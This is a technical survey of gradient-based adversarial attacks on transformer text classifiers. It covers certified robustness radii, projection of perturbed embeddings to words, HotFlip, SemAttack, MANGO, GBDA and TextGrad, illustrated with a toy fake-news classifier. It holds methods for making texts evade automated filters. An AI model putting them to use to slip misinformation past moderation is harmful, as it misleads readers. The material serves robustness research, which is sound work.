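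More recent papers tighten the linear bounds. A ReLU whose input may be negative or positive has two natural choices of lower bounding line. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) carries both through the network and uses whichever gives the narrower range at each step. This makes certified radii on transformers up to 4.68 times larger but roughly doubles the running time.

Huang et al. and Liu et al. both try to improve the planes that bound a product. Shi's lower plane is exact at one corner of the range and least accurate at the opposite corner, and a second plane does the reverse. Any weighted mixture of the two is also a valid bound, with the same average error. But the proof depends on the error at the perturbation that reduces the margin most, so both papers tune the mixture for each text. Huang et al. report verifying 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

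Liu and colleagues tested review classifiers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. They moved one word at a time under an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Their radii were up to 3.6 times as large as with Shi's method, but the search raised the average time from 11 seconds to 974 for the six-layer SST model and from 4 seconds to 281 for TinyBERT. A quick rule that picks one of the two planes added only about a second but produced smaller gains. The factor of 3.6 is a best case, and on a three-layer model with a fixed radius, tuning raised the proven margin by only 0.5% on average.

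### What a radius implies for word changes

A proof that the verdict is the same everywhere in a region covers only the words whose embeddings lie in that region. In the toy example, a certified radius of 0.3 around "secretly" is correct, but it doesn't cover "quietly", which is 0.54 away and changes the verdict. Another word, "privately", might be even further away, at (1.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.67, yet leave the score at exactly 0.53.

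The reverse inference fails as well. A perturbation of length 0.34 changes the toy's verdict, but no word lies that close to "secretly".

On average, the certified radii in the table are smaller than the distance to the nearest verdict-changing word, as they must be. The balls they define may contain few other words, or none. Liu and colleagues concede that the balls in their own method may hold few words that make practical sense. Enlarging a ball brings in more words, but also many more vectors that no text produces, and the proof fails if even one of those vectors changes the verdict. A large ball can also contain words that ought to change the verdict. Shi's search through the vocabulary accepts any word, so replacing "great" with "terrible" would count, although a sentiment classifier should change its verdict in that case.

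The norm also matters. For the one-layer Yelp model, the certified radius is 48% of the distance to the nearest verdict-changing word under L2, 27% under a per-coordinate limit and 13% under L1. This is probably because the embeddings of two words differ a little in most entries, which adds up to a large L1 distance, while the most harmful L1 perturbation can put its whole budget into a single entry. L1 proofs, like those for TinyBERT, are therefore a particularly indirect guide to word changes.

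Anyone with BERT's weights can quickly compute the distance from one token's embedding to every other token's, but it is hard to find a certified radius in the same model to compare those distances with. Shi and colleagues left BERT out because they could not verify it tightly enough, and Liu and colleagues report results for no model larger than TinyBERT. The distances in the table come from small models trained from scratch, so they do not apply to BERT or RoBERTa.

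A ball around each token's original embedding, however large, also doesn't cover edits that change the number of tokens, such as inserting "not" or misspelling "nuclear" so that it splits into several pieces. These edits add vectors and shift the positions of the ones after them.

### Balls, boxes and convex hulls

Running the classifier on each candidate word is enough to check a single replacement, so no region is needed. When many words may change at once, there can be too many combinations to check this way. With four synonyms for each of twenty words, there are 5²⁰ versions of the text, about 95 trillion. A proof over a region can cover all of them together, and the region should fit the synonyms as closely as possible.

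For synonym swaps, Zhang and colleagues use the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the synonyms. A box suits interval bounds because it consists of a minimum and a maximum for each entry. Jia and colleagues used interval bounds in 2019 to train networks with provable robustness to word substitutions, though Shi and colleagues note that this work covered convolutional and recurrent networks. The tiny radii in the table suggest that plain interval bounds are of little use on a transformer not trained for them.

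In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), Dong and colleagues proposed the convex hull of a word's synonyms instead, which is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings. Suppose the toy's synonym list for "secretly" contains "privately" at (1.3, 0.4) and "covertly" at (0.6, −0.7). Each of them keeps the verdict "fake". But whether a proof succeeds depends on the region:

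| Region around the three words | Lowest score inside it | Can one prove "fake"? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (a triangle) | 0.32 | yes |
| Smallest box | −0.45 | no |
| Smallest ball centred on "secretly" | −0.52 | no |

The proof over the box fails at the corner (0.6, 0.4), which combines the first entry of "covertly" with the second entry of "privately" and is not the embedding of either word. With 768 entries there are far more such combinations, while the hull of three words is still a flat triangle. The box also contains "quietly", which is not on the list but does change the verdict. If we add "quietly" to the list, a proof over the hull correctly fails too.

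The toy's score is linear, so checking the three corners of the triangle is enough. In a transformer, the lowest score may lie inside the hull, at an average of several word embeddings that no text can produce. A proof over the hull can then fail even though every listed word is safe. The proof also requires approximate bounds to track the hull through the attention layers.

Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences in which every word could change. They report a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times longer than certifying them. Such a proof is closer to what a fake news filter needs than a proof for a ball of fixed radius, but it covers only the synonyms on the list.

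### Accuracy against budget

A classifier has a different critical size for each text. A plot of after-attack accuracy against the budget ε summarises them. The true accuracy at ε is the share of texts that the classifier gets right and whose critical size is larger than ε. Attacks sometimes miss a perturbation that would work, so a curve measured with PGD lies on or above the true one. The share of texts with a certified radius of at least ε gives another curve, which lies on or below the true one.

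It is unclear whether anyone has published such a curve for a fake news classifier attacked in embedding space. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) made related measurements on sentiment classifiers in *Elephant in the Room*. They fixed the accuracy in advance and searched for the ε that produced it, over several orders of magnitude. On Yelp reviews, the targets were about 90%, 80% and 70%. For the attacks that perturb embeddings along a gradient, text quality dropped sharply between 90% and 80%. Most of the attacks they compared could force accuracy down to 30% or lower, but doing so severely damaged the text.

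These results cover only part of the curve, and they come from a different kind of attack, on recurrent and convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues replaced each perturbed vector with its nearest word before measuring accuracy, so ε had to be large enough to reach another word. That can take a much larger perturbation than changing the verdict through the embeddings alone.

For news articles, the curve would also depend heavily on how many tokens the attacker may move. Shi and colleagues proved robustness for one or two perturbed words in a short sentence, and allowing the second word cut the certified radius by about half. An article can fill all 512 of BERT's positions. If the attacker may move every token at once, the critical size per token is probably far smaller than any single-word figure.

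## How is a perturbed embedding turned back into a word?

An attacker who can only submit text needs a token for every perturbed vector. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour projection, measures the distance from the perturbed vector to each row of the embedding matrix and picks the token with the closest row:

$$t_i' = \arg\min_k \lVert E[t_i] + \delta_i - E[k]\rVert_2$$

The attacker then submits the text that these tokens form.

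### Projection in the toy classifier

The toy's vocabulary has six words so far: "officials", "secretly" and "met" from the text itself, plus "quietly", "privately" and "covertly". The FGM attack with a joint budget of 0.35 changed the verdict to "real" by moving "secretly" to (0.70, −0.05). That point is 0.33 from "secretly" and 0.36 from "quietly", so projection restores the original text and the verdict goes back to "fake". Here is the same attack with larger budgets:

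| Joint budget | Perturbed vector for "secretly" | Score before projection | Nearest word | Text after projection | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | (0.70, −0.05) | −0.05 | secretly | officials secretly met | 0.53 |
| 0.60 | (0.49, 0.06) | −0.46 | quietly | officials quietly met | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | (0.32, 0.14) | −0.78 | officials | officials officials met | −1.01 |

With a budget of 0.6, projection replaces "secretly" with "quietly" and leaves the other two words unchanged. The attacker now has a text that anyone could post and that the classifier labels "real". But projection weakens the attack, raising the score from −0.46 to −0.10. With a budget of 0.8, the perturbed vector is closest to the row for "officials", and the text becomes nonsense.

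Projection can also land on a plausible word that doesn't change the verdict, because it picks words by distance, not score. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "discreetly" at (0.65, −0.2). With the budget of 0.6, the perturbed vector would be 0.30 from "discreetly" and 0.40 from "quietly", so "discreetly" would be the closer word. But "officials discreetly met" has a score of 0.04, so the verdict is still "fake".

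### How far a vector has to move

Let $d$ be the distance from the original token to some other token, and θ the angle between the perturbation and the direction of that other token. The perturbed vector is closer to the other token than to the original one only if

$$\lVert\delta_i\rVert\cos\theta > \frac{d}{2}$$

So one word turns into another only if the part of the perturbation that points towards the other word covers more than half the distance between them. For "quietly", $d$ is 0.54 and the cosine is 0.75, so "secretly" has to move by at least 0.36. That takes a joint budget of 0.38. The critical size for the toy text was 0.32, so a budget between 0.32 and 0.38 changes the verdict in embedding space but not in text.

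The gap is probably much wider in BERT, because a gradient in 768 dimensions rarely points towards any word. If BERT's 30,000 tokens lay in random directions from the current one, the best-aligned token would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with the gradient. Projection could pick that token only if the perturbation were more than three times as long as the distance to it. This is a rough estimate, since real embeddings are not arranged at random. But it suggests that an attacker who relies on plain projection needs steps so long that the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour where they end.

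### Nearest-neighbour attacks on real classifiers

Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, combined nearest-neighbour projection with FGM and with DeepFool, an image attack that repeatedly steps towards the closest point on the decision boundary. On IMDB film reviews and Reuters newswires, they reported fooling classifiers by changing only a few words, and in many cases only one. They withdrew the paper two days after posting it, noting that it lacked "some crucial details", so these claims need independent support. *TextBugger* (2018) used FGSM and DeepFool with the same projection as baselines for its attack.

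Xu and colleagues tested such attacks on review classifiers and got much worse texts. They measured overlap with the original wording by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, and counted only texts whose classification had changed. The figures below are for short Yelp reviews and a recurrent network with attention, which had 96.8% accuracy before any attack. Accuracies after the attacks are approximate because the methods could not all reach the same target accuracy.

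| Attack | BLEU at about 93% accuracy | BLEU at about 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, then nearest words | 34.6 | 2.7 |
| FGM, then nearest words | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepFool, then nearest words | 20.1 | 3.1 |
| Nearest words, inserted one at a time | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 92.6 | 80.0 |
| TextFooler | not reached | 88.5 |

At 75% accuracy, the plain projection attacks left almost nothing of the original wording, and Xu and colleagues describe the typical output of the FGSM and FGM versions as word salad. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to pick replacements directly from the vocabulary, and TextFooler both kept most of the text at the same accuracy.

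The fourth row is a 2019 attack by Tsai and colleagues. It also projects perturbed vectors to their nearest words, but it inserts those words into the text one at a time, starting where the classifier is most vulnerable. This raised BLEU from 3–5 to 41, so much of the damage to the text probably comes from replacing many words at once. FGSM is especially prone to replacing many words because it moves every token's embedding by the same distance, so a budget large enough to change one word may also change many others.

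These 2020 results show that plain projection is a poor attack on a recurrent network, but they don't show how well it would work on BERT.

### Perturbing only towards existing words

One remedy is to stop the perturbation from pointing into empty space. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, build each token's perturbation from the directions of its ten nearest neighbours:

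$$\delta_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,u_{ik}, \qquad u_{ik} = \frac{E[k]-E[t_i]}{\lVert E[k]-E[t_i]\rVert_2}$$

The method applies the FGM formula to the weights α instead of to the embedding, so each weight is proportional to the slope of the loss in the direction of one word. To produce a text, it finds the largest perturbation and replaces the word at that position with the neighbour the perturbation points to.

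For "secretly" in the toy example, the score falls by 1.17 per unit of distance towards "quietly" and by 0.33 towards "covertly", and doesn't change towards "privately". "Quietly" gets the largest weight, so the attacker replaces "secretly" with it whatever the budget. A budget of 0.35 is no longer too small, because the attacker doesn't round the perturbed vector.

The slope gives only a first-order estimate, so the attacker still has to run the model on the new text to see whether the classification has changed. The perturbed vector also still mixes several directions, and no word corresponds to it. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes the restriction as keeping each perturbation in the subspace spanned by the neighbours' directions. In Sato's review classifiers, which use 256-dimensional word embeddings, this subspace has at most ten dimensions.

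Sato and colleagues used recurrent LSTM networks and mainly wanted to improve training and make perturbations readable. They give example texts but no attack success rate or average share of words changed. In one example, replacing "this" with "that" before "sorry movie" changed the classifier's prediction for an IMDB review from negative to positive. In another, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse". A sentiment classifier should change its prediction after that replacement, because the meaning has changed. Directing perturbations toward existing words therefore does not ensure that the text keeps its meaning.

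For comparison, they looked for the word that best matched an unrestricted FGM perturbation. The best match was "Analyze" for the marker at the end of a review, and the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY" for "practise" in a learner's essay. They explain that the unrestricted perturbations barely pointed towards any word, which fits the estimate for random directions above.

### Choosing the candidates in advance

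*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) allows a perturbation in any direction but restricts which words can replace a token. Before the attack, it collects a candidate set $S_i$ for each token from up to three sources: typos, synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and words whose contextual vectors lie close to the token's own when BERT is run on the sentence. Those vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, so "experienced" gets candidates like "skilled" when it is an adjective and "encountered" when it is a verb. With all three sources, a token has about twelve candidates on average.

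The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted margin loss,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\,\max(m, -\kappa)$$

where $m$ is the margin of the correct label, $c$ sets the weight of the attack against the size of the change, and κ is the lead at which the attack stops pushing. After every gradient step, each perturbed vector goes to the nearest member of its own candidate set:

$$t_i' = \arg\min_{k\in S_i}\lVert E[t_i]+\delta_i-E[k]\rVert_p$$

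In the toy example, a set containing "secretly", "quietly", "privately" and "covertly" would rule out "officials officials met". With a budget of 0.8, the attack would produce "officials quietly met" instead. The set would not help with a budget of 0.35, because the nearest member would still be "secretly". The repeated steps address this by letting the perturbation grow until some token changes.

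Wang and colleagues mainly attacked a BERT model that assigned Yelp reviews one of five ratings with 70.6% accuracy. The attack success rate was 42.4% with typos alone, 84.6% with WordNet synonyms alone and 91.3% with contextual neighbours alone. With all three sources together, it was 97.6%, and the attack changed 4.3% of the words. They report that accuracy fell to 2.4%, which suggests that their success rate also counts reviews that BERT had already misclassified. Among the reviews it originally got right, the rate would be about 96.6%.

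When the attack aimed for a specific wrong rating, usually the most extreme one in the opposite direction, it succeeded against BERT 93.8% of the time and changed 10.2% of the words. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, the untargeted attack succeeded 92.6% of the time and changed 15.6% of the words. SNLI sentences are short, so each replacement is a larger share of the text. Wang and colleagues also attacked a BERT model that sorted Chinese news into 14 topics with 81.8% accuracy. That attack succeeded on 99.0% of texts and changed two tokens on average.

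Human annotators chose the correct sentiment for 93.9% of a sample of attacked Yelp reviews, compared with 95.6% of unmodified ones. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because annotators chose between the true rating and the wrong one the attack targeted. It would not have detected a smaller shift in meaning.

### Changing few tokens and avoiding repeats

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, take their replacements from the whole vocabulary and use the objective to keep their number small. They minimise

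$$-L(x+\delta) + \alpha\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$$

where $L$ is the classifier's training loss. The penalty adds up the lengths of the tokens' perturbations without squaring them. A squared length has almost no slope near zero, so a squared penalty would let every token move a little. The slope of an unsquared length is the same however short the perturbation is, and a token starts to move only if its gradient is longer than α.

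The toy example shows the effect if we use the score in place of the loss. The gradient lengths are 1.57 for "secretly", 0.45 for "officials" and 0.22 for "met". With α = 1, only "secretly" moves.

After each gradient step, the attack projects every token to the embedding with the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors but ignores their lengths. The chosen word can therefore differ from the nearest one by distance. In the toy example, the vector (0.49, 0.06) is closest to "quietly" by distance but to "privately" by cosine similarity, and "officials privately met" still scores 0.53.

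If the projected sentence is new, the attack can continue with a gradient step from that sentence. Another step of the same length and direction from "privately" would reach (0.79, 0.66). The closest word by cosine is "quietly", which would change the verdict.

If the projected sentence has already come up, the attack discards the projection and continues from the unprojected vectors. This lets several short steps add up until they reach a different word. Otherwise, a short step could be projected back to the same sentence forever, because the gradient there would be the same each time. The attack starts with a high α and lowers it only if it fails, so it first searches for a solution with few changes.

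Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked GPT-2, another transformer, which they fine-tuned separately for each dataset. Its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.4% on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. On MNLI, which has sentence pairs like those in SNLI, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 3.0% when the attack edited the first sentence and to 1.3% when it edited the second. These are success rates of about 96% to more than 99%. An attack counts as failed if a sentence-embedding model rates the new text as too dissimilar to the original. The paper plots the share of changed tokens against α but gives no average for these main results.

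The paper's examples show how loose that similarity check is. In one, replacing "Linux" with "PC" in two places changed the label of a story about Motorola and HP from science and technology to business. The sentence still reads well, but it makes a different claim about what the companies are selling. In a negative restaurant review, changing "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality" was enough to change the label to positive.

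### Reading the words from deeper layers

During pre-training, BERT learns to fill in missing words using an output layer called the masked-language-model head, which takes the top-layer vector at a position and scores every token in the vocabulary. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, use such a head in place of nearest-neighbour projection. They optimise a perturbation of the input embeddings with a text version of PGD. The perturbation's effect grows from layer to layer, and the head then decodes the perturbed top-layer vectors into words.

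The perturbation now only has to change which token the head scores highest, rather than cover half the distance to another row of the embedding matrix. The highest-scoring token also depends on the neighbouring words, because the top-layer vectors do, so the new words should fit their context better.

Yuan and colleagues report that their attack performs better overall than strong baselines on three datasets and produces more fluent and grammatical texts. The attack also works with gradients from a substitute model, which they use to attack models whose own gradients they cannot compute. However, a later paper, *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023), describes this method's decoding step differently, as replacing each token with the one whose embedding is closest to the optimised vector.

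Sooksatra and colleagues, whose decoder writes a whole new text from one perturbed vector, train it together with the encoder and a small topic classifier to minimise

$$R(X, X') + \lambda\,L(c(E(X)), Y)$$

Here $R$ compares the decoder's output $X'$ with the original text $X$, token by token. The second term measures how well the classifier $c$ can recover the topic $Y$ from the encoder's vector, $E(X)$. This term rewards vectors that keep the topic, but only the token-by-token comparison rewards keeping names or events. This may explain why the decoder turned Olympic cycling into Indian cricket and still produced sports news.

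The decoder always produces words, so there is no projection step that could undo the attack. The changes of topic were uneven, though, with sports news becoming world news in 27.7% of cases and world news becoming sports news in only 2.4%. The paper doesn't report the share of words changed, which would mean little because the decoder rewrites the whole text.

### How much the rounding costs

Comparing the success rate of one attack on one classifier just before and just after projection would measure the effect of projection directly, but such pairs of figures are hard to find. The closest substitute is from Gaiński and Bałazy, who compare two ways of rounding the same kind of attack on BERT.

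One method represents each position in the text as a set of probabilities over the vocabulary and feeds BERT the weighted average of the corresponding embeddings. During the search, a position can be 60% "secretly" and 40% "quietly", but it must end up as a single word. The simple version of the method optimises all the probabilities and then rounds all positions to single words at the same time.

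Their main method, MANGO, rounds one position to a token, re-optimises the remaining positions to compensate, and repeats this until the whole text consists of tokens. It starts with the position whose token probabilities are most spread out, because rounding there is likely to do the most harm and the other positions can compensate better while more of them are still free. For each position, MANGO tries several candidate tokens and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

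Both versions minimise the same loss, which combines the margin with terms for fluency and similarity to the original. These are BERT's accuracies before and after each attack, on 1,000 texts per task:

| Task | Before the attack | All positions rounded at once | One position at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 2.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 98.2% | 30.5% | 0.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 99.9% | 35.1% | 8.5% |
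| MNLI, first sentence edited | 94.7% | 31.6% | 2.4% |
| MNLI, second sentence edited | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.3% |

On AG News, rounding everything at once leaves the classifier's accuracy 41 percentage points higher than rounding step by step does. Some of that difference comes from MANGO's extra optimisation and its trials of several candidates. But Gaiński and Bałazy also tracked the loss on nine film reviews, and the simple version reached a lower loss than the other methods before rounding, then its loss rose sharply as soon as it rounded the text. So the continuous search worked well, and most of the failure seems to come from rounding. The texts came from BERT's training data, which explains the very high accuracies before the attack.

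An attacker can also avoid rounding all at once by drawing texts at random. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues optimise probabilities over tokens in a similar way, then sample texts from them until one changes the verdict. In the same experiments, this left the classifier with 12.9% accuracy on AG News, much lower than with rounding all at once but higher than with MANGO. On Yelp, sampling left 4.5% accuracy and MANGO 8.5%. *TextGrad* (2022) also samples texts from continuous values, and it jointly optimises which positions to change and which tokens to put there.

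MANGO's careful rounding takes more computation than the simple version, and the amount grows with the length of the text. It needed an average of 496 queries to BERT for an AG News item and 1,647 for a film review, while the simple version needed about 100 for each. Attacking a full news article this way would probably take a lot of computation, although an attacker could reduce the amount by allowing changes in only a few positions. MANGO can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them.

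## How can the gradient pick replacement words directly?

A projection attack moves an embedding first and then looks for a word. An attacker can also start from the words. The embedding matrix contains the position of every token in the vocabulary, so the attacker can combine it with the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would change the loss.

### One dot product per word

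Replacing token $a$ at position $i$ with token $b$ shifts the embedding there by $E[b]-E[a]$. This shift is a perturbation like any other, so the usual first-order estimate applies:

$$\Delta L \approx g_i\cdot(E[b]-E[a])$$

Here $g_i$ is the part of the loss gradient that belongs to position $i$. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate in its attack and derives it from one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in loss is the slope with respect to $b$'s entry minus the slope with respect to $a$'s. The model multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix to get the embedding, so these slopes are $g_i\cdot E[b]$ and $g_i\cdot E[a]$, and subtracting them gives the formula above.

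HotFlip picks the position and replacement token with the largest estimated rise in loss. One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$ for every position, and multiplying the embedding matrix by $g_i$ then scores every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at position $i$. For the eleven tokens of the headline, this scoring takes about 258 million multiplications, roughly a quarter of what BERT needs for one forward pass over the same text. Testing every one-token replacement on the model itself would take about 336,000 forward passes.

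In the toy classifier, the gradient of the "fake" score at "secretly" is (1.4, −0.7). "Quietly" differs from "secretly" by (−0.2, 0.5), so the predicted change is 1.4 × (−0.2) − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.63, which takes the score from 0.53 to −0.10. If the vocabulary also includes "openly", at (−0.3, 0.5), the predicted change for that word is −2.31, which takes the score to −1.78. Both predictions are exact because the toy's score is linear.

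### Why the search prefers words that reverse the meaning

An unconstrained search would choose "openly", but "officials openly met" is the opposite of the original claim. The formula's estimate grows in proportion to distance, so a distant word in the right direction ranks above a near synonym, and "openly" lies almost exactly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a classifier has learned to treat secrecy as a sign of fake news, words for openness will be among the strongest replacements.

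Ebrahimi and colleagues warn about this, giving the example that they expect a film review's label to change if "good" is changed to "bad". They allow a replacement only if the two words are the same part of speech and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also don't replace stop-words such as "the" or swap a word for another form of itself. *OutFlip* (2021) formulates the word-level rule in the same way, maximising the estimated rise in loss under a similarity threshold and a part-of-speech condition.

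In the toy example, this threshold rules out "openly", whose cosine similarity with "secretly" is −0.67, and keeps "quietly" at 0.85. It also narrowly rules out "covertly" at 0.79, though "covertly" is a much better synonym than "quietly". In a real vocabulary, an antonym can pass the threshold because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. For example, "better" and "worse" had neighbouring embeddings in the classifier that Sato and colleagues attacked.

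Because of these constraints, Ebrahimi and colleagues found successful HotFlip edits of one or two words for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those that a convolutional network had classified correctly. One edit replaced "good" with "terrific" in "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". The original character-level version was far more effective. By changing up to 10% of the characters in a news item, it made a topic classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine items in ten.

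Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used an earlier, cruder version of this idea in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They looked for the dictionary word whose difference from the current word best matched the gradient in sign, entry by entry. This ignores the size of both the difference and the slopes. In the toy example, "quietly", "openly", "officials" and "met" all match the desired signs perfectly, so they tie. There are fewer ties with 128 entries per embedding, as in their review classifier.

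Papernot and colleagues changed about 9 of the 71 words in an average review, and the network misclassified every review, but these were the reviews it had been trained on. One edit turned "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, later tested the rule on randomly chosen positions and rated its success low compared with other attacks.

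### Where the estimate fails

A transformer's score is not linear, so the estimate can be wrong. The toy model with attention, in which a token's weight depends on its embedding, shows the size of the error. Its gradient at "secretly" is (2.43, −0.31).

| Replacement for "secretly" | Change in score, fixed weights | Estimated change, with attention | Actual change, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
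| quietly | −0.63 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| covertly | −0.21 | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| privately | 0.00 | +0.55 | +0.41 |
| openly | −2.31 | −3.38 | −1.77 |

The estimate is good for "quietly" and "covertly" but almost twice as large as it should be for "openly", the most distant word. As the embedding moves towards "openly", its attention weight falls from 0.70 to 0.19, so the rest of the move has less effect than the starting gradient predicts. An attacker should therefore run the model on HotFlip's top-ranked candidates before choosing one.

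Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, blame this estimate for the poor success of earlier gradient attacks. The estimate is accurate only very close to the original text, but the embeddings of synonyms may be far apart, and activations such as ReLU make the slope of the score change abruptly in between. Their attack uses the gradient only to choose which positions to edit, based on the length of each word's gradient, and then runs the classifier on combinations of replacements at those positions.

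One example is a story about a driver who stopped at a burger restaurant during a police chase. A recurrent network labelled it fake with 100% confidence. After edits such as "Man" to "Guy" and "Well" to "Okay", and a few paraphrased phrases, the network labelled it real with 77% confidence.

Choosing several replacements at once is harder, because each one changes the gradient for the others. Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general. HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial edits and recomputes the gradient after each replacement. With ten partial edits and three replacements, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes for the headline. Measuring every option exactly would take about ten million forward passes.

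*TextGrad* compares HotFlip with a greedy search that chose from the same kind of candidate list, 50 tokens per position, but ran the classifier to measure the effect of each edit instead of estimating it. On BERT, HotFlip succeeded on 56% of short film reviews from SST-2 and the greedy search on 88%. On AG News the figures were 49% and 60%. Since the candidates were equally good, most of HotFlip's deficit probably comes from its estimates. Researchers have still used HotFlip on fact-checking models, partly because it needs so little computation.

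### Probabilities over the whole vocabulary

The attack by Guo and colleagues, which they call GBDA, adjusts token probabilities over many steps instead of ranking words once, like the methods that Gaiński and Bałazy compared. It gives each position $i$ a row of adjustable numbers $\Theta_i$, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the row into probabilities $\pi_i$, and the classifier receives the weighted mean of the embeddings:

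$$\pi_i=\mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_i), \qquad e(\pi_i)=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,E[j]$$

In the toy example, the mixture of 60% "secretly" and 40% "quietly" has the embedding (0.92, 0.00) and a score of 0.28. But an attacker who samples a single word from these probabilities gets either "secretly", which scores 0.53, or "quietly", which scores −0.10.

To bring the search closer to real texts, GBDA adds random noise to each row before the softmax and divides the sum by a temperature $T$:

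$$\tilde\pi_{ij}=\frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij}+n_{ij})/T)}{\sum_k\exp((\Theta_{ik}+n_{ik})/T)}$$

The noise $n_{ij}$ comes from the Gumbel distribution, and the result is called a Gumbel-softmax sample. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for "secretly" and 1.1 for "quietly". The mixture is then 62% "quietly" at a temperature of 1 and 99% "quietly" at 0.1, which is almost a single word. As the temperature approaches zero, each sample approaches a single word, which is "quietly" with probability 40%. At any temperature above zero, the output varies smoothly with Θ, so the attacker can compute a gradient.

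GBDA then minimises

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)=\mathbb E\big[\max(m(\tilde\pi)+\kappa,\,0)\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)$$

The first term is the margin loss, with κ as the required lead. NLL is low when a language model assigns the word sequence a high probability, so this term favors fluent text. The last term, ρ, is one minus BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with its most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context. The two λs set the weights of fluency and similarity relative to the margin loss.

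Guo and colleagues start with most of the probability on the original tokens and take 100 optimisation steps. They then draw up to 100 texts, stopping at the first one the classifier misclassifies. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB film reviews, and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 6.6% on AG News and from 93.8% to 7.6% on IMDB.

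Without the fluency term, a story about Turkey's talks with the European Union contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the new text read well enough, but the European Commission had become the "eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona. The classifier's label changed from world news to business. Changing those names may count as a small edit for a topic classifier, but someone spreading a particular false claim needs the names to stay the same.

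GBDA works on tokens, so the text it produces may not split into the same tokens when the classifier reads it. For example, it might join "jui" and "cy" into "juicy", which the tokenizer then splits into "juic" and "y". Guo and colleagues found such mismatches for about 2% of tokens and measured accuracy after splitting the texts again. A more serious drawback is that GBDA needs 336,000 adjustable numbers for the headline and would need almost 16 million for a 512-token article, although most successful edits change only a few tokens.

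### Deciding where to edit and what to write

TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues, reduces the size of the problem by giving each position a short list of candidates. A language model proposes tokens that fit the context, and filters remove antonyms, stop-words and fragments of words. The attack then adjusts two sets of numbers together. A number $z_i$ between 0 and 1 is the probability of editing position $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing candidate $j$ if it does. The limits are

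$$\sum_i z_i\le k, \qquad \sum_j u_{ij}=1$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens the attack may change. If $z$ for "secretly" is 0.9 and "quietly" has a probability of 0.8 among its candidates, a sampled text contains "quietly" 72% of the time.

At every step, TextGrad draws 20 actual texts from these probabilities and uses their average gradient to update $z$ and $u$. It then returns both to the permitted range, as PGD does with a perturbation. Because the classifier receives whole tokens throughout the search, TextGrad avoids much of the damage that other methods do by rounding at the end. When Hou and colleagues removed this sampling, the success rate fell from 90% to 78% on SST-2 and from 69% to 54% on AG News. These figures exclude restarts from new starting points, which added three to six points.

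The loss combines the margin with a penalty for words that fit the context poorly. The margin term drops to zero once the classifier's prediction changes, so the remaining steps improve fluency. The attack then samples 20 more texts from the final probabilities and keeps the most fluent one that changes the prediction.

Joint optimisation helps most when few edits are allowed. *TextGrad* reports success on 32% of SST-2 reviews when at most 5% of the words can be changed, compared with 20% for the best rival. When the limit is 25%, the gap is smaller, at 94% compared with 88%.

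### Cost, success and naturalness

All the figures below come from attacks on BERT in *TextGrad*. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Attack | Success, SST-2 | Perplexity, SST-2 | Success, AG News | Perplexity, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 278 | 49.3% | 398 |
| Greedy search, no gradient | 87.8% | 428 | 60.4% | 524 |
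| GBDA | 85.7% | 314 | 70.3% | 457 |
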